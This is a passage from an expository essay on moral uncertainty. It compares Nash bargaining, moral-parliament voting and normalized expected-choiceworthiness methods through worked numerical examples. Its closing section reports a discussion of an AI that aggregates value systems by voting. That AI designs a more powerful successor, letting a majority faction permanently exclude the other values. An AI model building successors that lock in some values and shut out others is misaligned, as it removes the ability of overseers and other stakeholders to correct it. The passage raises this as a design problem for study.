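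The Nash formula is as timid as possible about stakes across theories, because no increase in stakes can compensate for any loss of credence. Its defender can reply that the argument against timidity requires a single scale for the payoffs, which separate moral theories lack. This reply is good if comparisons between theories are meaningless, but not if they are merely difficult.

### When the improbable theory wins a bargain

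Nash can still select the favourite option of a theory in which you have almost no credence. Suppose that theory 1 favours a₁, theory 2 favours a₂, and the only other options are lotteries between them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that asymmetric Nash selects a₂ outright when

p₂/p₁ > [(u₁(a₁) − u₁(a₂)) / (u₁(a₂) − u₁(d))] × [(u₂(a₂) − u₂(d)) / (u₂(a₂) − u₂(a₁))]

where d is the disagreement point. The following invented case meets the condition.

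| | Theory 1 (99%) | Theory 2 (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 200 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 199 | 1.5 |
| Disagreement point | 0 | 0 |

The left side is 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101. The right side is 1/199 × 1.5, or about 0.0075, so a₂ wins. Under MEC, with the scores taken at face value, a₁ would win by 198.0 to 197.0.

This is not fanaticism in the usual sense, because theory 2 does not win by assigning enormous stakes. Multiplying or dividing all its scores by a million would not affect the result. Because theory 2 prefers a₁ to the disagreement point here, the second bracket is greater than 1, so a₂ can win only if choosing it reduces theory 1's gain from an agreement by no more than a tiny fraction, about a hundredth at 1% credence and about a billionth at a credence of one in a billion. (The reduction can be much larger if theory 2 prefers the disagreement point to a₁, because a₁ is then not a candidate.)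 In the present case, the choice of a₂ looks more like a small concession to theory 2.

But it is small only compared with the loss at the disagreement point. If theory 1 counts lives saved, someone who is 99% sure of theory 1 lets a person die because a failure to agree, which was never going to happen, would have led to 199 more deaths. If the disagreement point scored 198 on theory 1 instead of 0, a₁ would win easily. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt attribute such results to theory 1's weak bargaining position, and add that this explanation should not reassure anyone who finds the results objectionable. They leave open whether real cases meet the condition.

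### Normalized scales

MEC can also do without prior comparisons if it uses structural normalization, which puts theories on one scale by equalizing a statistical feature of their scores. One version, variance voting (also called variance normalization), divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, so multiplying all of a theory's scores by ten doesn't change the result. Jane therefore buys malaria nets on either version of her numbers, just as she does under Nash.

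Normalized MEC can also favor a compromise. With the scores used earlier for Bostrom's egoist, variance normalization selects the middle option, giving away a tenth, whenever credence in egoism is between about 45% and 87%. At Bostrom's 90%, giving nothing scores slightly higher. If there are only two options, normalization makes the gap between them the same size for both theories, so normalized MEC follows whichever theory you find more likely. The deathbed case is therefore as much an objection to normalized MEC as to the parliament.

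Cotton-Barratt argued for variance normalization in the LessWrong discussion. William MacAskill, then a doctoral student named Will Crouch, wrote in a LessWrong comment that something like the parliamentary model was right for theories that cannot be compared. But he thought its best specific form was to normalize the theories by their variance and maximize expected value, and he said Cotton-Barratt had convinced him of this. His later book with Bykvist and Ord rejects variance normalization where theories are comparable, because it ignores the kind of reasons that Sophie has.

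Like Nash bargaining, variance normalization can change its verdict when an option that nobody would choose is added. With equal credences, the grant-maker Abdullah should fund disease eradication under variance normalization if he considers only his three serious applications. Adding the rat research, which nobody would fund, widens the spread of values on the theory that counts all species, so normalization shrinks the differences between the other options on that theory. The verdict then switches to cash transfers, as it did under Nash when bargaining started from the worst outcomes. The repair is also the same, with the spread measured only across options that no other option beats on every theory. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalization can also prescribe a sequence of choices that is worse on every theory than the opposite choices.

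Nash and normalized MEC are nonetheless different rules. In an example from the LessWrong discussion, Cotton-Barratt imagined that you have an equal chance of facing a choice between A and B or a choice between C and D.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 2 |

The two theories mirror each other, so any structural normalization has to treat them alike. If your credence in theory 1 is 2/3, normalized MEC chooses A over B and is indifferent between C and D, since 2/3 × 1 equals 1/3 × 2. Under Nash bargaining, the random dictator point is worth 1 to theory 1 and 0.5 to theory 2. The parties agree on A for the first choice and on a probability y of C for the second, which gives them gains of y/2 and 1/2 − y over that point. The symmetric formula multiplies these gains, and the product peaks when y is 1/4. The asymmetric formula makes y equal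 to 1/3. If your credence in theory 1 rises to 0.7, normalized MEC chooses C outright, while symmetric Nash gives C a 32.5% chance. Cotton-Barratt noted that you can always find a normalization that fits a bargain after the fact, but that it would have to vary with your credences.

The difference comes from multiplying gains instead of adding scores. Maximizing the asymmetric Nash product is the same as maximizing the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. Because a logarithm rises ever more slowly, a given increase counts for more when a theory has gained little, which favors options that don't leave any theory with very little. The Nash approach therefore violates Independence, an axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom says that if one option is at least as good as another, it remains so when you mix each of them with the same chance of a third. So if two options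 are equally good, no lottery between them can be better than either, yet the Nash approach often ranks the lottery higher. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not count this as an objection in itself, since any real alternative to MEC has to violate some axiom of expected utility theory.

### Splitting a donation

The strongest intuitive case for bargaining is probably the urge to split a donation. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine that Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar spent on deworming is five times as choiceworthy as a dollar spent on soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory on which the reverse is true. If she gives d% of her money to deworming, its expected choiceworthiness is

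0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

MEC therefore sends all the money to deworming, which scores 340, while the marketplace gives Jane a 60–40 split, which scores 308. MEC would favour a split only if extra money did less and less good, or if all the options tied.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that the urge to split supports Nash. The formula depends only on the expected score on each theory. A 60–40 split is worth 340 on the deworming theory and 260 on the other. A lottery with a 60% chance of giving everything to deworming and a 40% chance of giving everything to soup kitchens has the same expected scores, so Nash ranks the two equally. But few people who want to divide their money would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin for all of it. Either giving has diminishing returns in the cases that prompt the intuition, in which case MEC can explain it, or the intuition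 is mistaken. One could reply that if many donors toss coins, their combined giving is divided anyway. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt answer that this is a point about coordinating donors, and that a theory of moral uncertainty should be worked out first.

Kaczmarek and colleagues respond that the marketplace need not recommend coin tosses. Jane's money is divisible, so her representatives can each spend their share. For indivisible choices, one version of the theory follows the most likely result of the lottery instead of running it. This avoids recommending coin tosses but doesn't explain why splitting is better. Jane's representatives would be just as satisfied with the weighted coin, and they split the money only because it was divided among them at the start. If her gift had to go to a single charity, the version without coin tosses would send all of it to deworming, as MEC does.

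### A verdict withdrawn

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of MEC, because of how the Nash solution treats coin tosses and because its verdicts can change when you consider several decisions together. They thought fanaticism was the most plausible ground for resisting this conclusion. In the abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024, they instead call it "an open question" whether bargaining or MEC with structural normalization is better. The Global Priorities Institute's web page for the paper still carries the older abstract, so readers can easily mistake the earlier conclusion for the current one.

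The question is open mainly for people who doubt that theories can be compared directly. Anyone who thinks Sophie's reasons determine how much is at stake has grounds to prefer ordinary MEC to both Nash and normalized MEC, but then needs another answer to fanaticism.

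## What counts as one decision: bundling, cycles and dominated sequences

Delegates can trade only if they have at least two things to settle, and Kira's delegates had only dinner. A parliament's verdict on one choice therefore depends on which other choices it considers at the same time, so someone has to decide which choices count as one decision.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the problem with Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. On utilitarianism, killing the one is slightly better than letting two die, but where the money goes matters far more. On common-sense morality, giving the money to support homeless people is slightly better, but killing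 the one is much worse than letting two die.

| | Utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support the homeless | −10 | 10 |

In a grand-world model, Jenny makes a single choice among these four plans. The worst score on each theory is −10, so letting two die and funding extinction work gains 19 on both, and the Nash formula selects it. This plan follows each theory on the issue that matters most under that theory. With the exponents included, it wins at any credence in utilitarianism between 5% and 95%.

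In a small-world model, Jenny takes the choices one at a time. Each has only two options, so the formula again gives a coin toss for each, whatever the stakes. Every plan in the table therefore has a one-in-four chance. Her expected score is 0 on both theories, although she could have had 9 on both, and a quarter of the time she kills someone and also gives the money to the cause that utilitarianism ranks lower. Bargaining from the random dictator point leads to the same two coin tosses.

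Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard the grandest model, which covers everything you will ever do, as the most fundamental but completely impractical. They therefore think a usable theory must give much the same answers when you divide your decisions into smaller ones. The Nash approach fails this condition, which they call small-world consistency.

### Does MEC have the same problem?

MEC passes if the theories share a fixed scale. If we take the table's numbers at face value, letting two die is 1 unit worse than killing on utilitarianism and 19 units better on common-sense morality, so it is 9 units better on average. Funding extinction work is also 9 units better on average. Jenny arrives at the same plan either way, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. This requires the theories to treat the two issues as separate, so that the value of the donation doesn't depend on whether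 she has killed anyone.

MEC with structural normalization, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt chose as their main standard of comparison, can also have the problem, although they wrote in their 2019 draft that the problem "has no direct analog in the context of MEC". If Jenny normalizes separately within each two-option choice, her equal credences make both choices ties, so she may pick any of the four plans, including the one that scores −9 on both theories. If she normalizes across all four plans together, the theories already have the same spread, and the plan that scores 9 on both wins. Kaczmarek and colleagues also note that normalized MEC has a small-worlds problem, citing an unpublished manuscript by Lloyd.

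*Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) calls normalization within each decision "narrow" and recommends a "broad" alternative. Jenny would set the scale once, using every set of options she might ever face, each weighted by her fundamental prior probability of facing it. Her exchange rate between the theories would then stay the same from one choice to the next.

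Newberry and Ord observe in a footnote that the choice between a narrow and a broad agenda for the parliament is closely related to the choice between narrow and broad normalization. Both broad approaches require you to think about choices you don't yet face. Broad normalization is less demanding because it has to produce only an exchange rate, which Jenny can apply to each choice as it arises, whereas a lifetime parliament has to produce a whole plan.

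A bargaining theorist could use the same method. Any plan that the asymmetric Nash formula selects also maximizes a weighted sum of the theories' scores, in which each theory's weight is its credence divided by its gain. In Jenny's case both weights are 0.5/19, so the theories count equally. If she applies those weights to each choice separately, she lets two die and funds extinction work. Someone who could estimate each theory's gain from a lifetime of bargaining could do the same. But this would be MEC with an exchange rate taken from an imaginary bargain, and it's hard to see where the estimates would come from.

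### Majorities that go in circles

A parliament that votes can also contradict itself. Suppose you have equal credence in three theories, which rank three options as follows.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | worst | second |
| B | second | best | worst |
| C | worst | second | best |

Suppose two-thirds of the delegates would vote for A over B, two-thirds for B over C, and two-thirds for C over A. This cycle is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory, and Newberry and Ord call it a major theoretical defect. Cotton-Barratt had already sketched the same case in the LessWrong discussion.

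Such a cycle can leave you worse off according to every theory. Suppose you have pledged a grant to A and can redirect it for a £10 fee each time, which is a waste according to all three theories. The parliament votes to switch to C, then from C to B, then from B back to A. You are £30 poorer and the grant is pledged to A again. MEC with a fixed scale gives each option a single score, so it cannot produce such a cycle.

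Majority voting can do harm even without a cycle. In an invented example, three proposals come up on different days, and rejecting any of them scores 0 on every theory. Your credence in each theory is again one-third.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Proposal 2 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| Proposal 3 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each proposal passes by two to one, but every theory ranks the combined result below rejecting all three. Decision theorists call such a sequence dominated. If the delegates had considered the proposals together, they could have agreed to reject them all.

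Newberry and Ord face a dilemma over how many decisions the parliament should take at once. If it takes them one by one, delegates cannot trade votes across decisions, even when every theory would favour the exchange. Bundling more decisions reduces this problem, and settling everything in a single session removes it. But nobody could work out what such a parliament would decide. Ten yes-or-no choices allow 1,024 plans and twenty allow more than a million, and the real number is higher because later choices can depend on how earlier ones turn out. Newberry and Ord concede that the single session would offer "little or no practical guidance".

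Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense to decide when to convene the parliament, which means convening it when the moral stakes are not trivial and the options are fairly well defined. This is reasonable advice about when to stop and think, but it allows some dominated sequences of choices. They regard intransitivity as almost necessary for avoiding fanaticism, given Beckstead's argument that the alternative is timidity.

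### Learning more about morality

So far your credences have stayed fixed, but Gustafsson shows that methods that avoid intertheoretic comparisons can also go wrong when you expect to learn something. Suppose you have equal credence in two theories and know that a new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but not which one. After reading it, you will have 60% credence in the theory it supports, and the choice you then face will depend on which theory that is.

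| The paper supports | Your option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | Follow theory 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Theory 1 | Compromise | 4 | 4 |
| Theory 2 | Follow theory 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Theory 2 | Compromise | 4 | 4 |

Under My Favourite Theory, you follow whichever theory the paper supports. If theory 1 is true, the paper has a 60% chance of supporting it, so this plan's expected score on theory 1 is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. By symmetry, it is also 3.4 on theory 2. Always compromising scores 4 on both. You therefore know in advance, without comparing the theories, that your plan has the lower expected score whichever theory is true. This holds as long as your credence in the supported theory stays below 75%.

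The paper's conclusion determines which choice you face, which may seem odd. Gustafsson also gives a longer case in which a separate chance event determines it. Following My Favourite Theory still gives a worse result on both theories, 5.3 rather than 6, if the paper again moves you to 60%.

He names five methods that fail in this way: My Favourite Theory, My Favourite Option, the Borda Rule, variance normalization, and normalization that equalizes the range of each theory's scores. The last three fail when they consider only the options available at the time. His list doesn't include the parliament or Nash bargaining.

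His general argument is that, without intertheoretic comparisons, you can say only that the two theories disagree about each choice and that one is slightly more credible. A conscientious person then seems to have no option but to follow the more credible theory. He adds Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what you should do now does not depend on options you can no longer reach. Together, the argument and the principle lead to the plan that scores 3.4.

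This argument extends to Newberry and Ord's parliament if it meets after you have read the paper. Sixty delegates want to follow the supported theory and 40 want to compromise, and since they have nothing to trade, the 60 win. The general argument, as Gustafsson states it, doesn't apply to Nash bargaining, which tosses a weighted coin instead of following the more credible theory. But the result still holds. With a 60% chance of following the supported theory and a 40% chance of compromising, the expected score is 3.64 on each theory, still less than 4.

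A parliament that met before you read the paper would do better. Each side's favourite plan is to follow its own theory if the paper supports it and compromise otherwise, which scores 4.6 on that theory and 2.8 on the other. A coin toss between these two plans has an expected score of 3.7 on each theory, so both sides would agree to compromise whichever theory the paper supports. But you would then have to keep to the agreement after your credences had changed.

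Gustafsson objects that binding yourself like this ignores the moral evidence you have just received and gives special authority to the moment at which you made the plan. The first objection is less convincing here, because the delegates knew the evidence was coming and allowed for both possibilities. The second is harder to answer, because if you are now 60% confident in theory 1, it is unclear why you should defer to an agreement between delegates who represented you when you were 50% confident.

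MEC avoids such dominated plans as long as the exchange rate stays fixed, even if the rate is arbitrary. If the two theories' units count equally, you compromise in both cases. If theory 1's units count ten times as much, you follow theory 1 when the paper supports it and compromise when it doesn't. This plan is better than always compromising according to theory 1 and worse according to theory 2, so always compromising doesn't dominate it. Gustafsson doubts that anyone can justify a particular rate, but concludes that MEC "might still be our best approach to moral uncertainty" because a fixed rate keeps your choices consistent.

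### Bundling what you can decide now

Kaczmarek and colleagues deny that the size of a decision has to be arbitrary. They propose decisionism, an approach inspired by the philosopher Brian Hedden, on which your options are the plans you can decide on now. No one can decide on a complete plan for the rest of their life, except perhaps people who know they are about to die, so decisionism rules out the lifetime agenda. But Jenny can easily decide on any of her four plans. She should therefore choose among them in a single decision, let two people die and fund extinction work.

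This gives a reason for choosing one model over another, and it gets Jenny's case right. It also implies that Kira's parliament should consider more than tonight's dinner, since she could decide on a month of dinners at once. The authors are "cautiously optimistic" about the approach but leave open exactly what it means to be able to decide on something.

Unexpected choices are more difficult. Suppose Jenny has to allocate the money on Monday without knowing that on Tuesday she will have to choose between killing one person and letting two die. She has to make the two decisions separately, so under decisionism she is back in the small-world model, with two coin tosses and a one-in-four chance of the plan that is bad on both theories. Whether a good bargain between her theories is possible now depends on when she learned about Tuesday's choice, which is not morally important on either theory.

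A defender could reply that Jenny can adopt conditional plans. On Monday she could decide to fund extinction work and, if she ever has to choose between killing one and letting two die, to let the two die. The utilitarian delegates would gladly accept this plan. The common-sense delegates would give up a 50% chance of winning the funding decision, which is worth 1 unit to them, to raise their chance of winning the killing decision, which is worth 19 units, from 50% to 100%. They would prefer the plan to two coin tosses if they thought the killing decision had more than about a 5% chance of coming up.

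But Jenny has to think of the possibility first, and on Tuesday she has to keep the promise. By then the money is gone, and she can still either kill or let die. If we apply decisionism to those two options alone, the Nash formula implies that she should toss a coin after all. To prevent this, a defender of decisionism has to let earlier bargains bind later choices, which again raises Gustafsson's question of why an earlier plan should have that authority.

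A contributor to the LessWrong discussion suggested that the delegates negotiate behind a veil of ignorance, before they know which decisions will come up, and agree on a rule for all of them. This would cover Jenny's Tuesday, but only if the delegates had some idea of how likely each kind of decision was and the rule stayed in force after she learned which decisions she faced.

### Votes that remove delegates

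Some decisions determine who takes part in all later ones. Another contributor to the discussion described an AI that combines several value systems through something like voting and is designing a more powerful successor. If a proposed successor would represent only some of those systems, their delegates will vote for it, and if they form a majority, they can permanently exclude the others. The contributor reported that participants in two workshops had found no voting system that reliably prevented this. A special rule for such votes would need a definition of "constructing a successor" without loopholes. In reply, someone suggested that the delegates could agree in advance never to support such proposals, but acknowledged that some might refuse if they expected to be able to exclude their opponents first.
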